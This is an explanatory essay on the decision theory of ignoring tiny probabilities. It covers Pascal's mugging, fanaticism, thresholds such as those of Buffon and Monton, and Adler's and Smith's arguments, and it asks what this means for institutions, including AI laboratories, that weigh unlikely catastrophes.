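# Ignoring tiny probabilities as a shortcut for limited reasoners, and what follows for institutions deciding on AI risk

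## What it means to ignore a small probability, and why the reason for it matters

Rounding down means treating a small positive probability as zero when making a decision, without believing that it is zero. A person who drives to work without weighing the chance of dying on the way rounds down, and so does a public agency that declines to study a hazard because it looks too unlikely. Philosophers also call this "probability discounting", or "Nicolausian discounting" after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. They disagree about why anyone should do it. Some hold that it is part of rational choice itself, and others that only agents short of time, computing power or evidence have a reason to do it. The disagreement matters to funders, governments and AI laboratories deciding how much attention to give to unlikely catastrophes, because they can usually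 think longer and harder about a risk than a private person.

### Expected value and Pascal's mugging

Rounding down departs from a standard rule of choice, which is to pick the option with the highest expected value. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of all its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. Its expected value is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20, or €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected value falls to zero. Where the numbers measure how much an outcome matters to the agent, and not simply money, philosophers usually speak of expected utility, but the sum has the same form:

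EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o),

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o under option X and u(o) is its utility.

One common argument for the rule is based on long-run results. Someone who takes the €5 bet many thousands of times will almost certainly gain an average of close to €5 per bet. But Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that this argument works only on certain assumptions about which gambles the agent will face. If a policy's whole expected value comes from a prize that will almost certainly never arrive, even over a lifetime of tries, following the rule will almost certainly leave the agent worse off.

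Pascal's mugging is the best-known case of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in a blog post, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) presents it as a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to repay the money many times over. Pascal declines. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the probability that the man has these powers and will keep whatever promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Multiplied by Pascal's probability, that gives an expected gain of 100 happy days in exchange for one. Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

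The mugger offers a finite reward, unlike the infinitely good afterlife in Pascal's Wager. The case does require Pascal to keep valuing extra happy days even when their number is enormous. In the dialogue he puts no upper limit on their value and counts 2,000 days as twice as good as 1,000, though he would still hand over his wallet if there were a limit and it was high enough. The case also requires the mugger to name the reward only after Pascal has fixed the probability that the mugger will keep his word, a trick that Baumann (2009) identified. Pascal had been more careful earlier in the conversation, when he gave a tenfold repayment a chance of perhaps 1 in 1,000 and thought a repayment of 2,000 times the money much less likely than that. If he had kept lowering his probability as the promises grew, the offer might never have become attractive. This is a good reply to this particular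 mugger, but it is less secure as a general defence, because the probability has to fall at least as fast as the reward rises, and nothing guarantees that a reasonable person's probabilities will do so.

The problem can also arise without a swindler. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by a tenth of a percent, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. An agent who maximises expected value, and for whom ten times as many happy years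 are ten times as good, must accept every trade.

Fanaticism, as philosophers call it, is the general view that any sure modest good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. One can avoid it by holding that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point extra years add almost nothing. One can also avoid it by rounding tiny probabilities down to zero, which leaves the values unchanged.

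### Dropping outcomes and cutting tails

Bernoulli considered a coin game now known as the St. Petersburg game. The player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and receives $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 for three, and so on, doubling with each extra flip. Every possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on), so the total is infinite, though hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bernoulli answered that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

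Ignoring small probabilities requires a threshold below which the decision-maker rounds down to zero. Kosonen collects three proposals. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which sensible people do not worry about. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of fifty tails in a row. With Buffon's threshold, only the first thirteen flips of the St. Petersburg game count, and the game is worth about $13. Pascal keeps his wallet under all three thresholds, but only narrowly under Monton's, because 1 in 10 quadrillion falls below it while the 1 in a quadrillion chance Pascal gave that the magical powers exist does not.

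Someone who rounds a small probability down to zero keeps the original estimate and can return to it when new evidence comes in or a different decision comes up. If they actually believed the probability was zero, the ordinary rule for learning from evidence could never raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

There is more than one way to ignore small probabilities. In the naive version, the decision-maker lists the possible outcomes, drops each one whose probability is below the threshold, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. She then works out the expected value as usual. In the tail version, she ranks the outcomes from worst to best, removes a slice of probability equal to the threshold from each end, and rescales what is left. This removes the most extreme outcomes at each end if their combined probability is small enough.

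An example from Kosonen shows the difference. Lotteries A and B are identical except in one case, with a probability of 1%, where A pays $10 and B pays $100. The threshold is 3%, far higher than anyone would defend, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nothing | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Chance of $10 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Chance of $100 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Expected value, nothing ignored | $6.00 | $6.90 |
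| Naive version | $5.05 | $5.00 |
| Tail version | $5.11 | $5.11 |

B is the better lottery, since it never pays less than A and sometimes pays more. But the naive version ranks A higher. It drops the $100 prize from both lotteries, which removes two percentage points of probability from B but only one from A, and leaves B with an even chance of $10 or nothing. The tail version makes the two lotteries equal, and a decision-maker can then break the tie by comparing their full expected values, which favour B. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, proposes a close variant of the tail version that caps extreme values instead of removing them, so that a $100 prize in the tail counts as a $10 prize. With a cut of 0.03 at each end, both lotteries come to $5.10.

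A worse defect of the naive version is that its advice depends on how finely one divides up the outcomes. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics carry a 1 in 30 risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. That is far above every proposed threshold. But one could instead list the catastrophe by the hour, with one entry for a pandemic that ends civilisation between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055, another for one that does so between 14:00 and 15:00, and so on. A century has about 877,000 hours. If the risk is spread evenly over them, each entry has a probability of about 1 in 26 million, which is below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. The naive procedure then ignores every entry, even though the total risk is still 1 in 30. Listing the catastrophe by the microsecond would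 put each entry below Monton's threshold as well.

Counting equally good outcomes as the same helps only when the extra detail makes no difference to anyone, as with the colour of the mugger's coat. It doesn't help with the pandemic, because a catastrophe that comes an hour later leaves an extra hour of life and so is very slightly less bad. Pruss has a purer example, in which every outcome differs in value. A machine picks a whole number at random from −1 up to some large number, say 100,000, and the player receives that many dollars. The player can lose at most a dollar and will win about $50,000 on average, but each number has a chance of only about 1 in 100,000. With Buffon's threshold, the naive version discards every outcome and leaves nothing to rescale. The tail version discards only a few numbers at each end and still values the game at about $50,000.

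So the tail version is the better of the two, and later sections assume it wherever a definite procedure is needed. But it doesn't fully prevent fanaticism, because it removes an outcome only if that outcome lies at the extreme of everything the agent thinks might happen. Someone who already gives heaven a 1% chance thinks there is a substantial probability of something at least as good as the mugger's 1,000 quadrillion days. For her the mugger's reward is not in the tail, so under the tail version she should still pay him.

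A more serious limit, at least in practice, is that a rule for ignoring small probabilities does not ignore small changes in larger ones. This distinction is central to Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023). Suppose a decision-maker ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000. Offered a sure gain of 1 or a two-in-a-million chance of gaining a million, she takes the sure gain. Now suppose that she has roughly an even chance of the million whatever she does, and can either collect a sure 1 on top or raise her chance of the million by two in a million. The stakes are the same as before, but no outcome is improbable, so neither version of the rule ignores anything and both favour the tiny increase. Tarsney argues that voting and work to reduce existential risk nearly always look like this second choice. The catastrophe has some middling probability, and one person or one grant makes only a tiny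 difference to it.

Someone who wants to ignore minute differences as well must apply the threshold to something other than outcomes. Kosonen describes a version that applies it to states of the world, which are ways things might be that determine what each option leads to. In one state the catastrophe happens whatever the agent does, in another it doesn't happen whatever she does, and in a third her action decides whether it happens. If the third state is improbable enough, she ignores it. This version fits the thought "my contribution won't matter" quite closely, but it has its own difficulties. Announcing a threshold is therefore not very informative until the decision-maker also says what it applies to.

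### Limits on information and limits on thinking

All of this concerns how to round small probabilities down to zero. Whether to do so, and below what threshold, depends on the kind of reasoner making the decision.

Here, ideal rationality is the standard for an agent who may lack information but can reason without limit, error or effort. She can still be uncertain about how a fair coin will land, or whether a stranger is honest, because no amount of thinking will extract the answer from what she knows. But she always knows the result of a calculation. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person asked to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the standard theory of probability requires her to know it. In practice she would have to work it out, even if the computing cost more than the bet could win. Savage thought this wasteful and wondered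 whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, though he suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox. The ideal reasoner doesn't have this problem, because she can compute the digit without effort.

Bounded rationality is good reasoning and choice for an agent with limited time, memory and computing power. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the phrase in the 1950s while arguing against the textbook "economic man", who knows all his options, foresees their consequences and solves any optimisation problem they pose. (Economic man is thus better placed than the ideal reasoner just described, who may have very poor information.) Simon wanted to replace him with an account of rational behaviour suited to the information and computing capacity that living organisms actually have. Such an agent relies on heuristics, or shortcuts, which are simpler procedures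 she uses because the full ones take too much time, memory or computing power. We judge a shortcut by how well it does overall, so a good one can still give the wrong answer in a particular case.

A standard and a shortcut can coexist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with arithmetic. The same axioms determine which sums are correct for a child and for an adult, but a sensible teacher would give them different lessons, and nobody would use the axioms to teach either of them to add better. Rounding small probabilities down to zero might be part of the standard, like the axioms, or it might be more like a lesson, which is suited to the pupil and can be revised as the pupil improves.

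It makes a large difference to institutions whether ignoring small probabilities is a norm for ideal agents or a shortcut for limited reasoners. Suppose a private donor ignores risks below 1 in 10,000, and a foundation with fifty analysts and a great deal of computing power is deciding whether to do the same. If the norm holds for ideal agents, the foundation's resources don't matter. Even if its analysts could assess the risks below the threshold precisely, they would still have to ignore them, because the norm doesn't depend on anyone's inability to do the work. Defenders of such a norm can allow thresholds to vary, and Monton lets each person choose one within reason, but hiring more analysts would not in itself justify a lower one.

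If rounding down is a shortcut, the donor's threshold reflects the donor's situation. Perhaps it marks the point at which further thought takes more effort than it is likely to be worth, in which case an organisation that can do the same thinking with less effort may have reason to set a lower threshold. But more staff or computing power would not remove some limits. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* bases its case for rounding down on the resolution of evidence, meaning how far apart two probabilities must be before the evidence can distinguish them. Fifty analysts looking at the same thin data may be no better than one at distinguishing a risk of 1 in a million from a risk of 1 in a billion.

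## Would a reasoner without limits ever ignore a small probability?

Matthew Adler, a law professor, thinks that someone who could work out anything instantly and without effort should not ignore small probabilities. If he is right, ignoring them is not part of rational choice itself. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) is about American regulators, who often leave a hazard alone if it adds less than about one in a million to a person's lifetime chance of cancer. Adler wanted to know whether such cut-offs have any justification apart from the limitations of the people who use them.

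### A formula without a threshold

Adler's decision-maker is an ideal reasoner who also conscientiously does what morality requires. Adler then considers possible worlds, which are complete histories of the universe, and gives each world w a number s(w) for how good it is in terms of people's well-being. The decision-maker should choose the option A with the greatest expected welfare:

Σ P(w | A) × s(w),

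where P(w | A) is the probability of world w if she chooses A.

Now take any outcome O, such as a particular person getting cancer. O happens in some possible worlds and not in others, so the sum splits into two parts:

P(O | A) × V(O, A) + (1 − P(O | A)) × V(not-O, A).

Here V(O, A) is the expected welfare if she chooses A and O happens, and V(not-O, A) is the expected welfare if she chooses A and O doesn't happen. The same formula applies however unlikely O is. As the probability of O falls, weight shifts smoothly from V(O, A) to V(not-O, A), and O never suddenly stops counting.

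For example, suppose a regulator can license a product that brings a benefit of 10 if all goes well and a loss of 1 million if it doesn't.

| Chance of the loss | Expected value of the licence | Value if she treats chances below 1 in 10,000 as zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −990 | −990 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.9 | 10 |

The licence breaks even when the chance of the loss is about 1 in 100,000. This break-even point depends on the size of the loss, unlike a threshold for rounding down, which stays the same however large the loss is. If the loss were a thousand times larger, the licence would break even at about 1 in 100 million.

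The last row shows that rounding down is sometimes a very good approximation. Adler accepts this but thinks it irrelevant for an ideal agent. Any procedure that isn't equivalent to maximising expected welfare will pick a different option in some possible case, and an agent who can reason without using time or resources gains nothing from the error. A simpler rule might save time and resources, or restrain officials who would otherwise not do what they should, but neither reason applies to the agent he describes.

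The argument doesn't depend on welfare being the right thing to maximise. Adler gets the same result by replacing s with a measure of people's health, and he argues that moral theories based on rights or on a social contract give thresholds no better support. But the formula does depend on expected value. Adler calls expected utility theory the best available account of choice under uncertainty and says that consequentialists have no real competitor to it. Anyone who thinks ideal agents should ignore small probabilities rejects that view. Adler has shown that rounding down can't be part of maximising expected value, but someone could still doubt that an ideal agent should maximise expected value.

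### Tolerances and single lives

One reason for doubt comes from the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who argues in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that norms for practical activities always have a tolerance. A carpenter who has to cut a plank one metre long has done the job properly if the plank is very slightly too long, and no one could meet a demand for infinite precision. Making a decision is also a practical activity, so Smith thinks that for any decision, a fully rational agent need not consider outcomes whose probability falls below some small positive threshold.

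The comparison may support less than Smith needs. A carpenter's tolerance reflects how accurately people can measure and saw, and how much a small error matters to the finished table. Adler's decision-maker calculates perfectly and without effort, so only the effect of an error matters to her. When the stakes are high, a tiny error in a probability can change expected value enormously. A tolerance for errors in expected value would be easier to defend, but it would let her ignore a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths only if she could also ignore one certain death.

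Bradley Monton, who proposed the threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that because a person has only one finite life, she has little reason to care how well a policy would do on average over more gambles than she could ever play. A story from Kosonen supports this view. Satan offers Pascal the toss of a biased coin. If it lands heads, humanity will live in bliss on a vast number of new planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan will return with the same offer. He can do this about 20 million times before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Satan first puts the chance of ever getting heads at one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). When he discovers that the chance is even lower, he enlarges the prize to compensate. Pascal maximises expected value, so he accepts.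 If his descendants do the same, humanity will almost certainly suffer for a billion years and get nothing in return.

More computing power would not help Pascal, because he already knows the odds. His problem is that he and his descendants will not live to see enough tosses. So if Monton's argument works, it also works for ideal reasoners who are mortal.

One could answer Monton by considering all of a person's decisions together, but this answer seems weakest in the cases that worry him. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people, thinking about a long series of decisions, would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This is persuasive for ordinary risks. In an example from the essay *Expected Value Fanaticism*, one charity saves one person for certain and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000.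 Someone who faces this choice 500 times would save 500 people by always picking the safe charity, but would have a better than 99% chance of saving at least 1,000 by always picking the risky one. Now suppose the risky charity's chance is one in 10 quadrillion, with a prize large enough to make up for it. After a million donations, the donor would still have only about one chance in 10 billion of having saved anyone.

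A series of decisions can also be a problem for Monton, because small risks add up. Someone who ignores a 1 in 20,000 chance of death every day for 20,000 days, or about 55 years, has a 63% chance of dying from one of these risks. Having only one life is then a reason to take them seriously. Monton largely avoids the problem because his own threshold is so low that no human life contains enough risks of that size to matter. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 does have the problem, unless one applies it to the combined risks of a lifetime.

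### Ignoring what would be abnormal

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) rejects Adler's view that only limited reasoners can benefit from ignoring unlikely outcomes. He thinks considering every possibility can lead even a reasoner without limits to the wrong decision.

In one of his examples, many people would refuse to kill an innocent person to prevent any number of mild headaches, but would happily drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for one friend. If every headache is equally bad, someone who maximises expected utility can refuse the killing in all such cases only by treating a death as infinitely bad. She would then have to refuse the drive too, because it might end in a fatal accident, and any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinite. Someone who ignores the small chance of an accident can have both preferences.

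Smith's later paper, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, describes a shopper choosing between two grocery shops. One is closer and cheaper, but the route to it passes some diplomatic buildings, so she is slightly more likely to hit an envoy's car, which could disrupt urgent negotiations and lead to nuclear war. An expected utility calculation could easily favour the other shop. Smith thinks that she may decide on distance and price instead, mainly because including nuclear war could lead to a decision that is intuitively irrational, or at least not rationally required. Leaving it out is also quicker.

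However, Smith doesn't think a low probability is enough to make a risk ignorable. Suppose someone loads a single bullet into one of a huge number of revolvers, picks a revolver at random, points it at an innocent person and pulls the trigger. With enough revolvers, this is less likely to kill anyone than the drive to the pharmacy. But no one deciding whether to do this could legitimately ignore the chance of killing the person.

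According to Smith, the drive differs from the revolvers because a fatal accident would be abnormal. The more special explanation an outcome would need, given the agent's evidence, the more abnormal it is. A death on the drive would have to be explained by something like failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness. Picking the loaded revolver would need no special explanation, since one of the revolvers had to be picked and it could as easily have been that one. Smith therefore sets a threshold for abnormality, ignores states of the world above it, and calculates expected utility over the rest. He calls the underlying idea "normic risk".

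Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object that Smith's theory allows people to ignore dangerous levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials, because such levels are very unusual. Smith replies that something rare need not be abnormal. High radon would call for explanation if the materials had just passed a thorough test, but not merely because average levels are low. He accepts that some catastrophic possibilities will count as ignorable and thinks this is the right result. In *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk*, Smith (2026) suggests reinterpreting the theory in reply to critics who argue, among other things, that risks add up.

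Even if Smith is right, his theory gives little support to rounding down by probability. An agent who follows it may have to count some extremely unlikely outcomes while ignoring others that are more likely. It also offers no protection against fanaticism when a fair lottery decides who gets the prize. A winning number needs no more explanation than any other, so a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days would still count if it came from a fair draw. And Smith leaves open whether an agent may also choose by ordinary expected utility in his 2022 paper, and allows it in the later one, so a reasoner who pays the mugger need not be making a mistake. (Monton is stricter and thinks she would be irrational to pay.)

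### Dominance and money pumps

Rounding small probabilities down to zero can also lead an agent to choose a dominated option, meaning one that is no better than an alternative in any state of the world and worse in some. In an example from Lundgren and Stefánsson, option A yields 1 whatever happens, while option B yields 1 except in one very unlikely state, where it yields −1. An agent who ignores that state will regard the options as equally good and may choose B.

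Yoaav Isaacs's reply to Nicholas Smith, *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), makes an objection of this kind. Tarsney cites it when noting that a policy of ignoring improbable states or outcomes easily conflicts with dominance. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) describes two related problems. An agent who ignores a state won't care whether it brings a bad outcome or a much worse one, and she will turn down any bet on that state, however good the terms.

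Martin Smith considers two replies. The agent could accept that if she may ignore the unlikely state, she may treat A and B as equivalent. Or she could use full expected utility to break ties, which favours A. The tail version described earlier can use the same tie-break. The tie-break deals with strict dominance, but it is a rather limited repair. If B paid a penny more than A in the likely states, there would be no tie, and she would choose B however terrible its result in the unlikely state.

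Money pumps raise a different problem. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent prefers to make, that leaves her worse off for certain. Kosonen explains how such arguments might support expected utility theory, which follows from four conditions on preferences:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
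- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other such gamble is worse.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, with the same thing happening otherwise.

An agent who violates any of these conditions can be money-pumped. If ideal agents can't be exploited in this way, they must maximise expected utility.

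Rounding down violates Independence. Suppose an agent uses the tail version with a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Ticket X has a 1 in 5,000 chance of paying a billion, and ticket Y pays 1,000 for sure. Cutting the top 1 in 10,000 from X leaves it worth about 100,000 to her, so she prefers X. Now suppose she will receive a ticket only if a ten-sided die lands on 1. Her overall chance of winning the billion with X is then 1 in 50,000, which falls entirely in the tail, so the chance of X is worth nothing to her. A one-in-ten chance of Y is still worth about 100, so before the roll she prefers Y.

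Someone can take advantage of this. The agent starts with the right to receive X if the die lands on 1. She pays 1 to exchange it for the right to receive Y if the die lands on 1. If it does, she pays another 1 to exchange Y for X. She now has X, as she would have without trading, but is 2 poorer. If the die lands on anything else, she gets nothing and is 1 poorer. Either way, she would have been better off not trading.

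She might escape by foreseeing the later exchange and declining the earlier one, or by making a plan and sticking to it when her preferences change. Kosonen considers various such strategies and still regards this money pump as a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities. But it doesn't follow that Pascal was right to hand over his wallet, because Kosonen argues that the standard conditions also require utility to have an upper limit, and Pascal's has none. The forum post *Concerns with difference making risk aversion* points out that an agent with unbounded utility may also be open to money pumps unless she makes careful commitments.

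### A thousand small improvements

Beckstead and Thomas don't assume expected utility. In their example, a devil offers a dying person a long series of tickets, each with a slightly lower chance of a far larger reward than the last. Someone might refuse a trade because any loss of probability puts an already enormous reward at risk, so they give another series in which the person has very little to lose at each step.

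A raffle has a 10% chance of producing a golden ticket. Under the original plan, a machine saves 1,000 lives if the golden ticket comes up. A revised machine would save 10,000 lives but has a 1% chance of failing, in which case it would still save 999. Further revisions keep the 1% failure rate and change only the numbers of lives.

| Plan | Lives saved if the machine works (9.9%) | Lives saved if it fails (0.1%) |
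|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Revision 1 | 10,000 | 999 |
| Revision 2 | 100,000 | 998 |
| Revision 1,000 | 10^1003 | 0 |

Each revision multiplies the lives saved by ten in almost every winning case, but loses one life in the rare case of failure. Such a change is hard to object to. But if each revision is better than the plan before it, and betterness is transitive, then the last plan, a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives, is better than the original, a 10% chance of saving 1,000. This reasoning doesn't depend on the initial probability being 10%. Anyone who accepts such trades at every level of probability will eventually prefer a tiny chance of an astronomical reward to a modest good for certain, a preference known as fanaticism.

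An agent who rounds down must therefore refuse one of these improvements. Suppose the golden ticket has a 0.0101% chance of coming up, and she uses the tail version with a threshold of 0.01%. In the original plan, the cut leaves a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000 lives. In the first revision, the cut removes every case in which the machine saves 10,000 lives and leaves a one-in-a-million chance of saving 999, so she rejects the revision. She would still reject it if the machine saved 10^80 lives instead of 10,000, because close to the threshold a tiny loss of probability matters more to her than any gain in lives. This is hardly a tolerance like that of Nicholas Smith's carpenter, which allows small differences to be ignored.

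Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), reasons through similar trades and accepts the conclusion. Beckstead and Thomas argue only that every theory must be fanatical, refuse some apparently excellent trade, or give up transitivity, and they don't commit to any of the three. Tarsney adds that the existing arguments for fanaticism all rely on further assumptions. Some arguments assume constraints on an agent's attitudes to risk, and others assume separability, the idea that the value of helping people here doesn't depend on how things are going elsewhere in the universe. An opponent of fanaticism can deny these assumptions, though not very comfortably.

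### What fanaticism costs

The St. Petersburg game is a serious problem for fanatics. Suppose the prizes are units of utility instead of dollars. An agent who maximises expected utility will prefer a ticket for the game to any prize the game can pay, because every prize is finite and the ticket's expected utility is not. She knows before the coin lands that she will be disappointed with whatever she wins and would swap it for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas find it compelling that if one option is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than the other option. But on this principle the game would have to be better than itself, because it is better than each of its own possible outcomes.

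They construct a similar game for any fanatic, whether or not she uses expected utility. Whatever she starts with, there is some reward good enough that she would prefer a half chance of it, then a better reward such that she would prefer a quarter chance of that to the previous reward, and so on. A game that offers all these rewards at these odds is better than any one of the rewards. Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero doesn't fully solve the problem. It returns if an agent's chance of playing the St. Petersburg game is itself below her threshold and she uses full expected value to break ties.

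Infinite rewards make fanaticism more extreme. A fanatic prefers some tiny chance of a very long but finite life to any fixed number of years, and an infinite life is better still, so she prefers any chance at all of living forever to any finite life for certain. Strong enough evidence against a finite reward would eventually persuade her to give up on it, but only proof would make her give up on an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas are unsure how much this matters in practice, since the chance of an infinite reward may be the same whether one buys cake or ice cream. They also argue that an agent who gives any credence to fanaticism, and who handles her uncertainty about value by maximising expected utility, must be fanatical herself.

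### Going round in a circle

The opposite extreme is anti-fanaticism, which Tarsney defines as the view that rationality requires an agent to prefer some sure goods to tiny chances of anything, however good. To apply to voting or existential risk, the view must also cover tiny changes in middling probabilities. Tarsney proves that this more general form leads to circular preferences.

Suppose an agent always prefers one extra happy day for certain to a one-in-a-million higher chance of getting a better life instead of a worse one, however much better it is. She starts with 1,000,001 happy days for certain. Divide the possibilities into a million equally likely states. The first trade adds a day in every state but takes away 1,000,001 days in one of them. She now has a one-in-a-million chance of 1 day, and otherwise gets 1,000,002. The next trade does the same with a different state, leaving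 her with a two-in-a-million chance of 2 days, and otherwise 1,000,003. She accepts every trade, because each gives her a sure extra day and worsens only one state in a million. After the millionth trade she has 1,000,000 days for certain, one fewer than at the start. She prefers what she started with, so her preferences are circular.

The same construction works for any sure improvement and any probability the anti-fanatic chooses. It requires only that every outcome could be at least slightly better, that a certain better outcome is preferable to a certain worse one, and that rational preferences are never circular. Tarsney considers dropping the last assumption. If an agent ignores only differences smaller than 10^−15, her preferences need never form a circle shorter than 10^15 steps, so it would be fairly hard to exploit her. He still regards allowing circular preferences as a very serious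 drawback.

The tail version avoids circular preferences because it still gives full weight to small changes in middling probabilities. Tarsney also describes a rule that ignores those changes. It compares two options percentile by percentile and disregards any advantage, however large, that appears only in a small enough range of percentiles. Someone who follows this rule resists every kind of long shot but has circular preferences.

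None of this shows that fanaticism is true. To turn the argument into one for fanaticism, Tarsney has to assume completeness and transitivity, and even then he gets only a weak form that is compatible with an upper limit on utility. He recommends that people who dislike fanaticism give up completeness instead. An ideal agent might have no preference between a sure good and a long shot without being indifferent between them. Once she picks one, she keeps her later choices consistent with it. She could make 999,999 of the trades above, but those choices would rule out the last one.

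### The price of a limit on value

If an ideal reasoner never rounds small probabilities down to zero and value has no upper limit, the mugger's argument still works on her, so long as her probability that he will deliver doesn't fall as fast as his promises rise. Greater reasoning ability only speeds up her calculation. Risk aversion may not protect her either. Beckstead and Thomas consider a theory on which cautious agents give extra weight to a gamble's bad outcomes. Even then, a tiny chance of a reward gets some positive weight, and a large enough reward makes up for that weight being small.

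The mugger's victim could keep her wallet if her preferences were incomplete. She could also keep it under Martin Smith's theory, because the mugger's magical powers would take so much explaining. The more standard alternative is an upper limit on value or utility, provided that it is low enough. Adler's reasoning applies unchanged to an agent with such a limit, because she maximises expected utility and still counts every probability, however small.

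This also has a drawback. Suppose that 10 billion years of happy life would bring her very close to the limit, and a fair coin will decide her future. Option A gives her 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives her 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. She chooses A, because the extra years are worth almost nothing to her and the extra hour of misery still matters.

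How close the world is to the limit can also depend on things no one can now affect. If enough good things have happened in the distant past or in other galaxies, greatly improving the lives of a billion very poor people might add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was full of horrors. One policy would benefit everyone alive if the official history is true, while another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. An agent with bounded utility may bet on this remote possibility and choose the second policy, because only if the theory is true is the world far enough from the limit for the benefits to matter much.

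Kosonen identifies another problem for people who think the value of a population's well-being is the sum of each person's. If they also accept bounded utility, they will sometimes have to choose options that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose they can either give everyone 10 units of well-being for sure or toss a single coin that gives everyone either 21 units or none. The coin toss gives each person a higher expected well-being, 10.5 units. But if 10 units each already brings utility close to its limit, an agent with bounded utility will choose the sure 10.

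## Setting a threshold from the cost of thinking

Nobody could carry out the calculation Adler gives his ideal reasoner, because it covers every possible history of the universe and a human brain can't store even one. People therefore have to make the problem smaller, and one way is to ignore unlikely possibilities. This reduces decision costs, which are the time, money and attention spent working out what to do.

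### Making the problem smaller

Analysts usually begin by simplifying what they value and how they think the world works. In Adler's example, economists who study tax systems typically assume that a person's well-being depends only on consumption and leisure, leaving out health, friendship and much else. They use a simple model of the economy to predict consumption and leisure. They can then compare short descriptions of what might happen instead of complete ones.

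Adding one unlikely model can greatly increase the number of cases an analyst has to consider. Suppose a regulator is choosing a limit for a chemical. She considers three models of how the dose affects the risk of illness, four levels of exposure and five levels of cost to industry, which makes 60 cases for each possible limit. A colleague then suggests a fourth model, in which the harm also depends on which of three versions of a gene a person carries. If she specifies the gene in every case, including those under the first three models, she now has 240. If she gives the new model only one chance in 5,000 of being right, she may prefer to drop it and keep the original 60. Adler thinks that analysts who consider several models can't avoid dropping some, because infinitely many curves could relate dose to harm and a reasonable analyst would give a very large number of them some chance of being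 true.

Dropping unlikely outcomes has the same effect. An engineer who ignores the least likely flood sizes doesn't have to work out what each option would lead to in those floods.

Regulators also use thresholds to decide whether to do a full analysis. They estimate the risk to the most exposed person, and if it is low enough they use a simpler method, such as choosing the least burdensome option. Suppose the full analysis takes 100 days, the simpler method takes 10, and estimating the risk for the threshold test takes 5. A hazard below the cut-off then takes 15 days, and a hazard above it takes 105. The test saves time overall if more than about one hazard in 18 falls below the cut-off. But a probability threshold saves little effort when the probability is hard to estimate. If the test takes 60 days, more than two thirds of hazards must fall below the cut-off for it to save any time.

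Saving effort isn't enough to justify a shortcut. Adler points out that an official could save nearly all of it by tossing a coin for every decision, or by ignoring any hazard that gives nobody more than a 1 in 10 chance of cancer. It is hard to say how much accuracy is worth giving up to save effort.

### When a risk isn't worth looking into

People often fail to insure against rare but very large losses, even at favourable prices. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) suggest in *Neglecting Disaster* that these people may still be maximising expected utility. Finding out how likely a rare event is takes money or effort, and this cost acts as a threshold that may stop them from buying insurance.

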